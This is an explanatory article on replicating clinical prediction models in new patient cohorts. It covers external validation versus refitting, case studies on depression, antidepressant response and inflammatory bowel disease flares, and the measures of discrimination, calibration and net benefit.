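# Replicating published clinical machine learning models in new cohorts

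## What a clinical prediction model is and what it means to replicate one

A clinical prediction model is a formula or algorithm that turns facts about a patient into a probability. Diagnostic models estimate the chance that the patient has a condition now, while prognostic models estimate the chance of a later event, such as a stroke or death. For example, PREDICT estimates a woman's chance of surviving five years after a diagnosis of early breast cancer, and the ISARIC 4C model estimates the risk that a patient with acute COVID-19 will get worse.

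Researchers publish new models much faster than they test existing ones. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* (Collins, Dhiman and colleagues, 2024) puts the number of prognostic models for COVID-19 alone above 600. *Number of Publications on New Clinical Prediction Models* (Arshi, Wynants and colleagues, 2025) estimates, from a random sample of 10,660 records, that nearly 250,000 articles across all of medicine had presented a new model by 2024. Each model came from one particular set of patients. Replicating a model means finding out whether it, or the method behind it, also works for patients whose data were not used to build it.

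### How researchers build a model

Suppose doctors at a hospital want to know which heart failure patients will return as an emergency within 30 days of going home. The numbers in this example are invented. Their entry rules include every adult who left the hospital alive between 2018 and 2021 after treatment for heart failure, except those transferred to another hospital. The 4,000 patients who meet these rules form the cohort.

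Each patient then needs an index date, the date on which the prediction is made, which here is the day of discharge. The model's inputs, called predictors, can only use data from before then. A blood test from the following week might predict readmission very well, but no doctor would have the result at discharge. The team chooses two predictors, age and whether the patient had an emergency admission in the previous year. The outcome is an unplanned admission within 30 days. This also needs careful definition, because local records may miss an admission to a different hospital.

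Training comes next. Software searches for the weights that best fit the predicted risks to what happened to the 4,000 patients. With logistic regression, the most common method for yes-or-no outcomes, the result might be:

linear predictor = −5.0 + 0.05 × age + 0.9 × (1 if there was an emergency admission in the previous year, otherwise 0)

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−linear predictor))

For a 70-year-old with an earlier emergency admission, the linear predictor is −5.0 + 3.5 + 0.9 = −0.6, which corresponds to a risk of 35%. For a 50-year-old without one, the linear predictor is −2.5 and the risk is 8%. Machine learning methods replace the weighted sum with a more flexible function. A random forest averages the results of many decision trees, and a neural network may have millions of adjustable numbers. The entry rules, index date, predictors and outcome have the same role as before.

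Last, the team tests the model internally, on data from the same source. This step is necessary because a model can fit chance patterns in its own data, which is called overfitting. Collins and colleagues showed this with records of 20,207 injured patients from the CRASH-2 trial. They repeatedly drew samples of between 200 and 10,000 patients and fitted a model with four real predictors, such as age and blood pressure, and ten variables of random noise. They scored each model on the patients used to fit it, using the C-statistic, a measure of ranking on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A model built on all the patients scored 0.815. In the small samples, the scores ranged from 0.7 to just under 1 and were much too high on average.

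The simplest way to get a more realistic figure is to hold back a random part of the patients for testing. Collins and colleagues advise against this because it leaves less data for both building and testing the model, and because a researcher can keep re-splitting the data until they get a result they like. They prefer cross-validation, in which each part of the data takes a turn as the test set, or bootstrapping, in which the team rebuilds the model on many random resamples and measures how much testing each model on its own resample overstates its performance. All of these methods still test the model on patients from the same hospital. If its doctors readmit patients unusually readily, or its clerks code heart failure in an unusual way, the test data will reflect the same habit.

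### Where the data come from

Most data for such models come from records collected for other purposes. Staff create electronic health record (EHR) data as they write notes, order tests and enter diagnoses during care. These data leave out people who never sought care, and a missing cholesterol result usually means that no doctor ordered the test. Insurance claims are bills that clinics and pharmacies send to insurers, with codes for diagnoses, procedures and drugs. Because each provider bills the same insurer, claims cover a patient's care at different hospitals for as long as the patient keeps that insurer. They show that a blood test took place, but often not its result.

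Survey data come from asking a chosen sample of people the same questions. For the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES), the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention selects a sample that represents the US population living outside institutions. Interviewers visit people at home, and staff in mobile centres examine them and take blood. The data therefore include healthy people who avoid doctors. But most participants take part only once, so researchers who want to predict later events must link the survey data to another source, such as death records.

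In a clinical trial, researchers recruit patients who fit strict criteria and measure them on a fixed schedule. The data are clean and often old. Alpers and Westphal (2026) built the example models in *An estimand framework to guide model and algorithm validation in predictive modelling* on the International Stroke Trial, which recruited 19,435 patients in 467 hospitals across 36 countries between 1991 and 1996. Volunteer cohorts such as All of Us, a programme of the US National Institutes of Health, enrol people who choose to join. Participants fill in questionnaires, many give blood and have their measurements taken, and they can agree to share their health records, so the data are part survey and part EHR.

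A predictor's meaning also depends on the data source. "Diabetes" may be a billing code in one dataset and, in another, a person's "yes" when asked whether a doctor ever told them they had it.

### Ranking patients and getting their risks right

A model's performance has two largely separate aspects, discrimination and calibration. Discrimination is how well the model distinguishes patients who will have the outcome from those who will not. The C-statistic, also called AUROC, measures it as the probability that a random patient with the outcome gets a higher predicted risk than a random patient without it. Calibration is how closely predicted risks match observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 20 in every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20% will have the outcome.

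The ten patients below are imaginary. Two of them, A and B, return to hospital.

| Patient | Returned within 30 days | Predicted risk | Same risk divided by three |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 95% | 32% |
| B | yes | 85% | 28% |
| C | no | 75% | 25% |
| D | no | 70% | 23% |
| E | no | 65% | 22% |
| F | no | 60% | 20% |
| G | no | 50% | 17% |
| H | no | 40% | 13% |
| I | no | 35% | 12% |
| J | no | 25% | 8% |

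There are 16 ways to pair a patient who returned with one who did not, and in all 16 the one who returned has the higher predicted risk. The C-statistic is therefore 1, a perfect score. But the predicted risks add up to six expected returns, and only two patients came back. Dividing every risk by three brings the expected number down to two without changing the order or the C-statistic. If the hospital sends a nurse to visit everyone with a risk of 25% or more, it would visit all ten patients using the original predictions, but only three, including A and B, using the corrected ones. A model can also have the opposite fault. If it assigned 20% to all ten patients, the expected number of returns would be correct, but the predictions wouldn't help the hospital choose whom to visit.

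When a model performs poorly in new data, the problem is more likely to be calibration than discrimination, according to Collins and colleagues. Researchers nevertheless check calibration less often. In *External Validations of Cardiovascular Clinical Prediction Models*, Wessler, Nelson and colleagues (2021) examined 1,846 tests of cardiovascular models on new patients. Of these, 91% included a C-statistic, which measures discrimination, but only 53% included any measure of calibration, however crude.

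### Reproducing, replicating and generalising

The US National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) defines three terms that suit clinical models well. Reproducing a study means running the same code on the same data and getting consistent results. Replicating it means studying the same scientific question with newly obtained data and similar methods. Generalizability is the extent to which the results apply in other contexts or populations.

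In the heart failure example, an outsider who uses the 4,000 records and the code to get the weights 0.05 and 0.9 has reproduced the model. A team at another hospital that assembles a cohort of its own discharged patients has begun a replication. The team can apply the finished formula unchanged (external validation) or follow the published method to estimate new weights (refitting). Judging whether the model generalises would take results from many places, perhaps including small rural hospitals and other countries.

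Reproduction can fail for trivial reasons, especially in machine learning. Beam, Manrai and Ghassemi (2020), in *Challenges to the Reproducibility of Machine Learning Models in Health Care*, point to default settings that differ between versions of the same software, and to the random seed, the number a computer uses to generate "random" choices during training. They cite a 2018 study of reinforcement learning, not medicine, in which changing the seed could inflate estimated performance as much as twofold. But a successful reproduction proves rather little. If the hospital's records missed the patients readmitted elsewhere, a rerun would miss them again. A replication can reveal such a fault. Beam and colleagues note that it also needs neither the original data nor the original code, which is a great advantage in medicine because privacy rules often restrict access to patient records.

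Authors disagree on what "reproducibility" and "replication" mean. For Collins and colleagues, testing a model on new patients from the same or a similar population assesses its "reproducibility", and testing it on a different population assesses its "transportability". The National Academies would count both tests as replication. *A scoping review on metrics to quantify reproducibility* defines reproducibility as the extent to which a study's results agree with those of replication studies, which is nearly the reverse of the National Academies' usage. *Machine learning generalizability across healthcare settings* distinguishes "technical", "statistical" and "conceptual" reproducibility, and only the technical kind means using the same data and code.

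The term "validation" is just as easy to misread. Marconi and Cabitza (2025) point out in *Show and tell* that in machine learning a "validation set" is often the part of the original data that developers use to tune a model. A "validated" model may therefore never have been tested on patients from anywhere else. Collins and colleagues consider the label "validated" unhelpful even after a true external test, because performance varies between places and periods and no single test can settle how well a model performs. Readers do better to ignore the label and check which patients the researchers used and whether they re-estimated any part of the model.

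### How many models anyone has tested again

The best-known count comes from the Tufts registry, a catalogue of cardiovascular prediction models maintained at Tufts Medical Center. It holds 1,382 models published between 1990 and March 2015. In March 2017, Wessler and colleagues searched the literature for tests of these models on separate groups of patients and found none for 807 of them (58%). The average was 1.5 tests per model, but the logistic EuroSCORE for heart surgery had 94.

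It also matters who does the testing, since a model's authors have a stake in the result. *Prediction models for cardiovascular disease risk in the general population*, a 2016 systematic review in the BMJ, covered 363 models. Of these, 132 (36%) had been externally validated, but only 70 (19%) by independent investigators.

Cardiology is a well-studied field, and validation is less common in medicine as a whole. In *External validation, impact assessment and clinical utilization of clinical prediction models*, Arshi, Cowley and colleagues (2025) randomly sampled 109 papers from 1995 to 2020 that presented regression models in any field, and traced the articles that cited them up to February 2022. Models from 18 of the papers (17%) were externally validated after publication, ten of them with independent investigators involved. The estimated chance of a validation within ten years was 16%.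 Including tests reported in the original papers raises the total to 25 papers (23%). These figures are probably somewhat low, because citation searches miss a good deal, but even if the true share were twice as high, most of the models would remain untested.

Arshi and colleagues estimate that, over the same 26 years, about 148,000 articles developed a model and about 36,000 externally validated one. That is roughly one validation article for every four development articles, a higher proportion than 17%. The two figures are compatible if validations elsewhere in medicine are concentrated on a few well-known models, as they are in cardiology.

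The sample of 109 papers excluded machine learning, for which the evidence is rougher. Marconi and Cabitza searched nine leading medical informatics journals and found terms for external validation in 3.7% of the machine learning articles from 2010 to 2023. The true rate per model is probably higher, because they searched only titles, abstracts and keywords, and some of the articles may not have presented a clinical model. Reviews that read the papers more closely found higher but still low rates. *Trends in the conduct and reporting of clinical prediction model development* (Yang, Kors and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 579 models built on EHR data. About 10% were externally validated in the same paper, with no improvement between 2009 and 2019. In *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, a review from October 2026, 21 of 169 studies of AI for kidney disease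 (12%) included an external test.

External validation seems to be becoming more common. Alpers and Westphal searched abstracts on clinical prediction models by keyword and found that 1 of 33 from 2001 mentioned external validation, compared with 604 of 4,354 (13.9%) from 2025, the highest share in the series. However, when they read 90 of the flagged papers from 2021 in full, almost a fifth had only discussed external validation as future work. External validation is also much more common in some fields than in others. In *End-of-life prognostic models in advanced cancer*, a review from July 2026, 46% of the models had been externally validated, though 11 of these were included in the review only because somebody had validated them.

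Doctors sometimes use a model before such tests are done. When Arshi and colleagues wrote to the 109 papers' authors, 34 replied, and 17 of those reported that clinicians were using or had used the model. Only four of the 17 models had an external validation after publication. Saelmans, Seinen and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models*, found a similar share, 27%, among 56 models in clinical use.

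One reason so few models were externally validated may be that some papers left out what readers needed to use them. Only 37 of the 109 papers contained the complete formula. Models that readers could use, whether from a formula, a chart or a points score, were externally validated at about four times the rate of the rest, although with so few validations the true ratio could be anywhere from 1.6 to 11.

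## Choosing a design: rerun the study, apply the finished model, or refit it

A team can replicate a published model by rerunning the original analysis on the original patients' data, applying the finished model to new patients, or refitting the model, which means estimating new weights from new patients' data. Each design tests something different, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

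### What each design tests

A rerun tests the published report. If an outsider gets the same C-statistic from the same records, the published figure follows from the data and methods. A rerun would probably also reveal a bug or an undisclosed exclusion, but it doesn't show how well the model works in other patients.

External validation tests the finished model by applying it to new patients without changing anything the developers estimated. A logistic model keeps its published intercept and all its published weights, and a random forest keeps every saved tree.

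Refitting tests whether the predictors carry information about the outcome in the new population. It doesn't use the published weights, so it cannot show that the original model works. In the invented heart failure model, an emergency admission in the previous year had a weight of +0.9. Suppose a second hospital sends nurses to visit everyone with such an admission, and these patients now return less often than the others. A refit there might produce a weight of −0.9, with the rest of the formula unchanged. For a 70-year-old with such an admission, the published formula gives a risk of 35% and the refitted one 8%. Both give 18% for a 70-year-old without one. The refitted model could therefore rank the second hospital's patients very well while the published model put many of them in the wrong order.

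Poor performance after refitting doesn't show that the original model is poor. Refitting on a small sample can produce unstable weights, while the original weights, estimated from a much larger sample, might still rank the same patients well.

A rerun needs the original data, and external validation needs the complete model. A refit needs only a good description of the method, so it may be the only option when a paper leaves out the formula and the code.

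When a team can both apply a model and refit it on the same patients, the comparison is informative. Grosser, Foes and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for heavy censoring in evaluating the risk stratification abilities*, did this for Huntington disease, an inherited brain disorder that a genetic test can reveal decades before symptoms begin. Four published models predict how soon a carrier will be diagnosed, which could help researchers recruit people close to diagnosis for trials of preventive treatment. An earlier comparison had tested three of these models on data used in building them.

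Grosser and colleagues tested the models on 3,113 undiagnosed carriers from ENROLL-HD, a newer international study. Of these carriers, 725 received a diagnosis during follow-up. The researchers first applied each model with its published weights. Then they kept the predictors, re-estimated the weights on ENROLL-HD, and scored each refitted model on patients left out of the fitting. The refitted models scored between 0.80 and 0.86 on a version of the C-statistic designed for studies in which most patients have not yet had the event. The scores with published weights differed from these by only 1% to 6%. The published weights had therefore transferred well, which the refit alone could not have shown.

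### Depression in young adults

Nichols, Ryan and colleagues (2016), in *Derivation of a prediction model for a diagnosis of depression*, wanted to help British general practitioners (GPs) recognise depression earlier in people aged 15 to 24. They used THIN, a database of anonymised UK general practice records. Their cases were 98,562 young people with a first diagnosis of depression or a first antidepressant prescription between 2000 and 2012. They matched each case with up to three controls of the same sex and a similar age at the same practice, for a total of 281,248 controls. The date of the case's diagnosis was the index date for the whole matched group, and the controls had no depression diagnosis by that date.

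Nichols and colleagues used two-thirds of the practices to build four models, for younger and older males and females. The candidate predictors included symptoms, other illnesses, social problems and the number of consultations in the previous year. They chose among these by backward stepwise selection, which starts with all the candidates and removes those with weak statistical support one at a time. In the remaining third of practices, the C-statistics ranged from 0.70 to 0.72.

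Nickson, Singmann and colleagues (2023), in *Replicability and reproducibility of predictive models for diagnosis of depression*, chose to replicate this study mainly because they could get data from the same database. They could not obtain the original records, so instead of attempting a rerun they spent a £17,000 research budget on newer records, which ran to November 2020. After removing the period that overlapped with the original study, they had 107,043 cases and 214,086 controls.

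Nickson and colleagues kept the age range, the definition of depression, the list of 54 candidate predictors, the four groups and the stepwise procedure. The original paper did not include the lists of clinical codes that define each predictor, but the original researchers supplied them on request. The new study used two controls per case instead of three because of its budget, and a different measure of neighbourhood deprivation because THIN had replaced the earlier one. Nickson and colleagues also removed a handful of patients with more than 50 GP visits in a year because they took those counts to be recording errors.

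They then applied the published weights unchanged to the new data. They also refitted the models on two-thirds of the data and tested the refitted models on the rest. The table gives the C-statistics.

| Group | Original test, 2000–2012 records | Published weights, newer records | Refitted weights, newer records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Females 15–18 | 0.719 | 0.870 | 0.886 |
| Females 19–24 | 0.699 | 0.860 | 0.880 |
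| Males 15–18 | 0.714 | 0.845 | 0.882 |
| Males 19–24 | 0.716 | 0.847 | 0.887 |

The third column shows the external validation. The original models ranked the new patients well, and new weights improved the C-statistic by only 0.02 to 0.04. If Nickson and colleagues had published only the last column, readers would know that the predictors were informative in newer records, but not whether the 2016 models still worked.

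The refit also showed that the modelling procedure gave unstable results. For males aged 15 to 18, stepwise selection kept 22 predictors in the original study and 18 in the new one, and only 14 were the same. For females of that age, the new model kept drug misuse as a predictor, but the original did not. The strongest predictors were mostly the same in both studies, but their estimated effects were larger in the new one. For females aged 15 to 18, the average odds ratio (the factor by which a predictor multiplies the odds of the outcome) rose from 2.4 to 7.1. Nickson and colleagues also tried six other methods, including random forests and gradient boosting, but the best beat stepwise regression by no more than 0.015.

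Models usually do worse on new patients, so a rise from about 0.71 to 0.86 with unchanged weights needs an explanation. Nickson and colleagues suspect a change in how doctors record "low mood". The entry appeared in the records of 5.9% of the original cases and 25.7% of the new ones, while among controls it stayed at about 0.8%. Changes to GPs' contracts in 2006 set strict timetables for assessing patients after a depression diagnosis, and some doctors may have responded by writing "low mood" first and diagnosing depression later. The model would then partly be detecting that a doctor already suspects depression, which is much less useful than an early warning. Nichols and colleagues had raised the same concern about their own data, where doctors may have been more likely to record a symptom when they already had the diagnosis in mind.

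Low mood probably explains only part of the rise. When Nickson and colleagues removed it and five similar predictors, such as anxiety and self-harm, from the refitted models, the C-statistics fell by 0.04 to 0.07 but stayed above 0.81, much higher than in the original study. The number of GP visits also mattered a lot. Cases averaged about five visits a year and controls 1.5, and removing this predictor lowered the C-statistic for females aged 15 to 18 from 0.886 to 0.828. Frequent visits can have many causes besides depression, and much of the improvement remains unexplained.

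The result also shows only how well the predictions rank people by risk. Nickson and colleagues chose to include two controls per case, so a third of the people in the new sample had depression, a far higher proportion than among ordinary patients. C-statistics from such a sample cannot show whether the predicted risks would be correct in a GP's surgery. Nichols and colleagues recommended a cohort study to estimate risk directly.

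### Response to antidepressants

STAR\*D, a US trial of depression treatment, enrolled 4,041 outpatients and moved those who had not recovered through up to four levels of treatment. In *Predictive modeling of treatment resistant depression using data from STAR\*D*, Nie, Vairavan and colleagues (2018) used information from enrolment and the first two weeks to predict which patients would still not be in remission after two treatments. Remission meant a score of 5 or less on a clinician-rated symptom scale. They trained several kinds of model on patients from 11 regional centres and tested them on patients from three others, where the C-statistics were about 0.70 to 0.78.

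Nunez, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Replication of machine learning methods to predict treatment outcome with antidepressant medications*, set out to rerun this analysis and then test the approach on different patients. They could not rerun it exactly because they could not get the older version of the trial data that Nie and colleagues had used. The public version yielded 480 predictors instead of about 700. It also did not identify the centres, so Nunez and colleagues held out a random fifth of the patients for testing. They wrote the software themselves, using the original settings where they had them.

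Nunez, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Correction*, corrected the replication's patient selection, sample sizes and results. The 2021 replication had included patients with any symptom score at the start of treatment, whereas Nie and colleagues had required a score above 5. Patients who start at 5 or below already meet the definition of remission. Applying the original requirement reduced the sample from 2,520 patients to about 2,180 and the best C-statistic from 0.81 to 0.79.

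The corrected rerun supports the original report. Nie and colleagues' best C-statistic was 0.78. For ten of the 13 combinations of method and predictor set, the new C-statistic was within 0.03 of the published one. The largest gap was for a logistic regression on all the predictors, which had a C-statistic of 0.77 in the rerun and 0.69 in the original. The random split may have made the new test slightly easier, because patients from the same clinic could be in both the training and the test data.

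Nunez and colleagues took their new patients from CAN-BIND-1, a trial in which 211 people at six Canadian centres took the antidepressant escitalopram for eight weeks. Nie and colleagues had suggested the Canadian programme for a further test, but their models could not be applied to its data, which lacked the clinician-rated scale and most of the predictors. Nunez and colleagues therefore trained new models on the US trial, using the 100 predictors that both trials had recorded and a version of the scale that patients fill in themselves. They also used new outcomes, which were remission on the first drug after eight or nine weeks and response, defined as at least a halving of the patient's symptom score. They then applied these models, unchanged, to the Canadian patients.

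This was a true external validation of the replicators' own models. Nobody applied the 2018 models to the Canadian patients or tried to predict the 2018 outcome for them. The test shows how well the general method transfers from one trial to another.

After the correction, 178 Canadian patients remained. C-statistics for remission were between 0.76 and 0.78, depending on the method. The random forest scored 0.77, the same as in cross-validation within the US trial. Response was harder to predict, with C-statistics of 0.64 to 0.69, and the random forest fell from 0.73 in the US trial to 0.68 in Canada. The smaller set of predictors explains little of this drop, since cutting them from 480 to 100 had lowered the US figure by only 0.01. Nunez and colleagues suspect that differences between the patients were responsible. In their 2021 comparison, half of the Canadians had an anxiety disorder,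 compared with 16% of the Americans, although the two trials had assessed this with different instruments.

The drop could also be chance. Only 32 of the 178 Canadians reached remission and 62 responded. A standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.67 to 0.87 for the remission figure of 0.77, and about 0.60 to 0.77 for the response figure of 0.68. The second interval includes 0.73. Nunez and colleagues treated even small differences as statistically significant because they had repeated each analysis 100 times with very similar results. But those repeats capture only the randomness in training the models, not the chance variation in which patients joined a small trial.

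### Flares of inflammatory bowel disease

Inflammatory bowel disease, which includes Crohn's disease and ulcerative colitis, can be inactive for months and then flare up. Akbar Waljee and colleagues built models to predict flares from US Veterans Health Administration records. Their cohort included 20,368 patients with a diagnosis between 2002 and 2009, according to *Predicting hospitalization and corticosteroid use as a surrogate for IBD flares* (2022), a summary by the government technology forum ACT-IAC. Health records do not label flares, so the models predicted a hospital admission for the disease or a prescription for steroid tablets. The best model, a random forest, had a C-statistic of 0.87.

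Most veterans are men, so it was unclear whether the approach would work for other patients. *Replicating prediction algorithms for hospitalization and corticosteroid use* (Gan, Sun and colleagues, 2021) tested this in Optum, a commercial database that pools records from hospitals and clinics across the US. Waljee and three colleagues from his institutions co-wrote the paper, so this was not an independent replication. The new cohort had 95,878 patients and 780,559 visits between 2007 and 2018. It was 57% women, and the patients were on average about ten years younger than the veterans. At each visit, the model predicted whether a flare would follow within six months.

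Gan and colleagues translated the published code into another programming language and trained new models on Optum data. They simplified some steps. They filled in missing laboratory values with the median for all patients, while the original team had used the median of the patient's own past results. They also did not exclude patients with *Clostridium difficile*, a gut infection that can resemble a flare, but it affected fewer than 2% of the cohort. The database had no record of steroid tablets given during a hospital stay, or of admissions to hospitals outside the Optum network.

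The new random forest had a C-statistic of 0.80, compared with 0.66 for a logistic regression with the same predictors. The random forest had also outperformed logistic regression in the original study of veterans. The number of earlier flares was the most important predictor in the new model. Gan and colleagues concluded that they had replicated the "modeling framework", with performance "noticeably lower" than in the original. Whether 0.80 counts as a successful replication of the original 0.87 depends on the standard, which a team should set before it sees the result.

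The conclusion about the framework is fair, but the study cannot show that the veterans' model works in community patients, because nobody applied it to them. For the same reason, the fall from 0.87 to 0.80 does not measure how much performance that model loses in a new population. The difference could come from the patients, the missing admissions, the simpler handling of laboratory values, or all of these. Gan and colleagues had considered testing the Optum models on the veterans, but data rules prevented it. Even that test would have evaluated only the new models.

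Even 0.80 may be too high. Gan and colleagues randomly assigned 70% of visits to the training data and the rest to the test data. Patients averaged about eight visits, so many had visits in both sets. Two visits a month apart share most of the same six-month window, and so usually the same outcome, as well as much of the same laboratory history. A flexible method such as a random forest can learn to identify individual patients from such details, and would then appear to predict better than it would for new patients. Splitting the data by patient would have avoided this problem.

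### Matching the design to the question

The usual mistake is to report a refit as an external validation. The two are easy to confuse because a refit uses data from a new place and normally includes a test on held-out patients. Gan and colleagues, for example, call their held-out visits the "validation cohort", although those visits came from the same database as the training data. If data from any of the new patients helped to set the weights or trees, the results do not show how well the original model performs in the new cohort.

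When the finished model is available, it is usually best to apply it first and then refit it on the same patients, as Nickson and colleagues and Grosser and colleagues did. Doing both takes little extra work once the cohort exists, and the difference between the two results shows how much worse the old weights perform than the refitted ones. The table lists the questions a team might ask and the design that answers each.

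| Question | Design | Example | Mistake to avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the published results follow from the data and methods? | Rerun the analysis on the original data | Nunez and colleagues, US trial (with a newer version of the data) | Taking agreement as evidence that the model works for other patients |
| Does the published model work for these new patients? | Apply the finished model with nothing re-estimated | Nickson and colleagues, published weights | Adjusting the model to the new data first and still calling the test external |
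| Do the predictors carry information in this population? | Refit on new patients and test on others from the same source | Gan and colleagues | Reporting the refit as an external validation of the original model |
| Would new weights do better here than the published ones? | Apply and refit on the same cohort | Grosser and colleagues | Scoring the refitted model on the patients used to fit it |
| Does the method produce models that work elsewhere? | Train a new model on one dataset and apply it unchanged to another | Nunez and colleagues, Canadian trial | Crediting the result to the model in the original paper |

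## Deciding beforehand what will count as success

Gan and colleagues concluded that they had replicated a modelling framework, although the C-statistic fell from 0.87 to 0.80. Another team could call the same result a failure, and neither would be wrong without an agreed limit on how far performance may fall. Collins and colleagues note that any judgement of what counts as inadequate performance is subjective. A team that decides after seeing its results can pick the standard that suits it, even without meaning to.

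### Why the standard has to come first

There is good evidence that researchers aim for round numbers. White, Parsons and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence of questionable research practices in clinical prediction models*, used a program to extract 306,888 C-statistics and confidence limits from abstracts in PubMed, a database of medical papers, and plotted the estimates in steps of 0.01. If researchers simply reported what they found, the plot should be a smooth curve, but it had many more values than expected just above 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and too few just below. Journals that prefer good results could cause a similar pattern, but the jump at 0.8 also appeared in *PLOS ONE*, which does not select papers for novelty or impact.

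White and colleagues list ways to raise a C-statistic above a threshold, such as changing the outcome, trying several methods of filling in missing values, removing patients who are hard to predict, and rounding 0.79 up to 0.8. Someone who applies a finished model to new patients can't adjust its weights but can still do all of these things. A team with a rival model may have the opposite bias and prefer the published one to fail. White and colleagues suggest published protocols and analysis plans as a partial remedy. For a replication, the team should ideally write the protocol before anyone compares the predictions with the outcomes.

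### Measures of ranking and calibration

Written as a formula, the C-statistic is:

C = (pairs ranked correctly + ½ × tied pairs) / (patients with the outcome × patients without it)

The simplest measure of calibration is the observed-to-expected ratio:

O:E = number of patients with the outcome / sum of all predicted risks

The ten imaginary patients in the first section had two returns to hospital when six were expected, so the ratio is 0.33. A ratio below 1 means the model overestimates risk on average, and a ratio above 1 means it underestimates risk.

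An average can be right while individual predictions are badly wrong, so researchers also fit a small logistic model to the new cohort:

logit P(Y=1) = a + b × linear predictor

Here Y=1 means the patient had the outcome, and the logit of a probability p is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). The linear predictor comes from the published model. A random forest or neural network has no linear predictor, so researchers use the logit of its predicted risk instead. Perfect predictions would give a = 0 and b = 1, where b is the calibration slope. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, with high risks too high and low risks too low, which is typical of an overfitted model. A slope above 1 means the predictions are too close to the average.

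Researchers can estimate the calibration intercept, a, in two ways. To measure whether predictions are too high or too low overall, they fix the calibration slope, b, at 1 and estimate only a. This version is also called calibration-in-the-large, and a positive value means that the predicted risks are too low on average. If researchers estimate a and b together, a describes only patients with a predicted risk of 50% (a linear predictor of 0), and the cohort may contain hardly any such patients.

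Suppose, with invented numbers, that fitting the calibration intercept and slope together gives an intercept of −0.9 and a slope of 0.7, and that a typical patient has a linear predictor of −3, or a risk of 5%. The corrected value is −0.9 + 0.7 × (−3) = −3, so the typical patient's prediction was already correct. Someone who mistook −0.9 for the intercept from a fit with the slope fixed at 1 would conclude that this patient's true risk was only 2%. A protocol should therefore specify which intercept the team will report.

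*Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* (Riley, Archer and colleagues, 2024) includes two examples that show why a team needs more than one measure. The first model predicts death within 30 days of a heart attack. It was built on 2,188 patients from one region of an international trial and tested on the trial's other 38,642. Its O:E ratio was an almost perfect 1.01, but its slope was 0.72. The second model predicts the return of breast cancer within five years. In 686 German patients, its slope was 1.10, with a confidence interval that included 1, but its O:E ratio was 1.27. A team that had chosen only the O:E ratio would have passed the first model and failed the second, and one that had chosen only the slope would have done the opposite.

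The integrated calibration index (ICI) summarises the size of the errors in one number:

ICI = average over all patients of |predicted risk − observed frequency at that risk|

The observed frequency comes from a smooth curve fitted through the outcomes. The ICI was 0.017 for the heart attack model and 0.109 for the breast cancer model, so the predictions were off by about 2 and 11 percentage points on average. The ICI does not show at which risks the predictions are wrong, or whether they are too high or too low, so Riley and colleagues want researchers to publish the curve too. The heart attack model was accurate up to a risk of about 15% and overestimated risks above 20%. Many researchers instead plot averages for ten equal-sized groups of patients. For the heart attack model, nine of the ten groups had predicted risks below 20%, so such a plot would have hidden most of the overestimation.

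The Brier score measures ranking and calibration together:

Brier score = average over all patients of (predicted risk − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 or 0

The original predictions for the ten imaginary patients score 0.25, and lower scores are better. That is worse than the 0.16 from giving every patient a risk of 20%, even though the original predictions ranked the patients perfectly. Dividing every original prediction by three improves the score to 0.13.

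Brier scores from different cohorts are hard to compare because they depend on how common the outcome is. In *Development, validation and recalibration of a prediction model for prediabetes*, Casacchia, Lenoir and colleagues (2024) built a model for undiagnosed prediabetes from one North Carolina health system's records and tested it on 2,348 participants in the NHANES survey. The Brier score, for which higher is worse, rose slightly from 0.160 to 0.163. Prediabetes was also more common in the survey (30% compared with 26%), which alone makes a higher score likely. The scaled Brier score adjusts for this by comparing the model with one that gives everyone the average risk. It is 1 minus the model's Brier score divided by the average-risk model's, so 0 means no better than using the average and 1 means perfect. By this measure, the model did better in the survey, scoring about 0.22 compared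 with 0.17 in the original data.

An intercept is easy to misinterpret. In the same study, Casacchia and colleagues write that the model overestimated risk in the survey, but the intercept was +0.10, which means the predicted risks were slightly too low on average.

### Net benefit

None of these measures shows whether using the model would lead to better decisions. For that, a team has to choose a risk threshold t at which doctors would act, and count the true positives (TP, patients above the threshold who have the outcome) and the false positives (FP, patients above it who do not):

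net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

Here n is the number of patients, and t/(1 − t) is the harm of a false alarm relative to the benefit of finding a true case. A doctor who would act at a risk of 20% accepts four false alarms for each true case, so each false alarm does a quarter as much harm as finding a true case does good.

The two cohorts below are invented. In both, the threshold is 20%, and the model flags 80% of patients with the outcome (a sensitivity of 80%) and 30% of those without it (a specificity of 70%).

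| | Original cohort | New cohort |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Patients with the outcome | 200 | 50 |
| True positives | 160 | 40 |
| False positives | 240 | 285 |
| Share of flagged patients who are true cases | 40% | 12% |
| Net benefit of the model | 0.16 − 0.24 × 0.25 = 0.10 | 0.04 − 0.285 × 0.25 = −0.031 |
| Net benefit of flagging everyone | 0 | −0.19 |
| Net benefit of flagging nobody | 0 | 0 |

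In the original cohort, using the model provides as much benefit as finding 10 true cases per 100 patients with no false alarms. In the new cohort, using it is worse than flagging nobody. Yet the model distinguishes cases from other patients equally well in both cohorts, with a C-statistic of 0.75 in each if patients' scores are reduced to "flagged" or "not flagged".

Net benefit is positive only when the share of flagged patients who have the outcome is higher than the threshold. In the new cohort, only 12% of patients with predicted risks of at least 20% had the outcome. The model therefore overestimates risk in these patients, and this miscalibration makes it harmful.

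A miscalibrated model can still be useful. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) worked through a test of ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Of 894 women, 434 had a malignant tumour. The C-statistic was 0.91, but there were 23% more malignant tumours than the model predicted. At a threshold of 10%, ADNEX flagged 414 of the malignant tumours and 164 benign ones, for a net benefit of 0.44. This was only slightly better than the 0.43 from giving every woman the more extensive operation.

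The team has to base the threshold on the medical decision and should choose it before the analysis, because it would learn little by searching afterwards for the threshold that makes the model look best. For ADNEX, clinicians from several countries gave a range of 5% to 40%. At 5%, a surgeon accepts 19 unnecessary extensive operations for each necessary one, and at 40%, only three for every two necessary ones.

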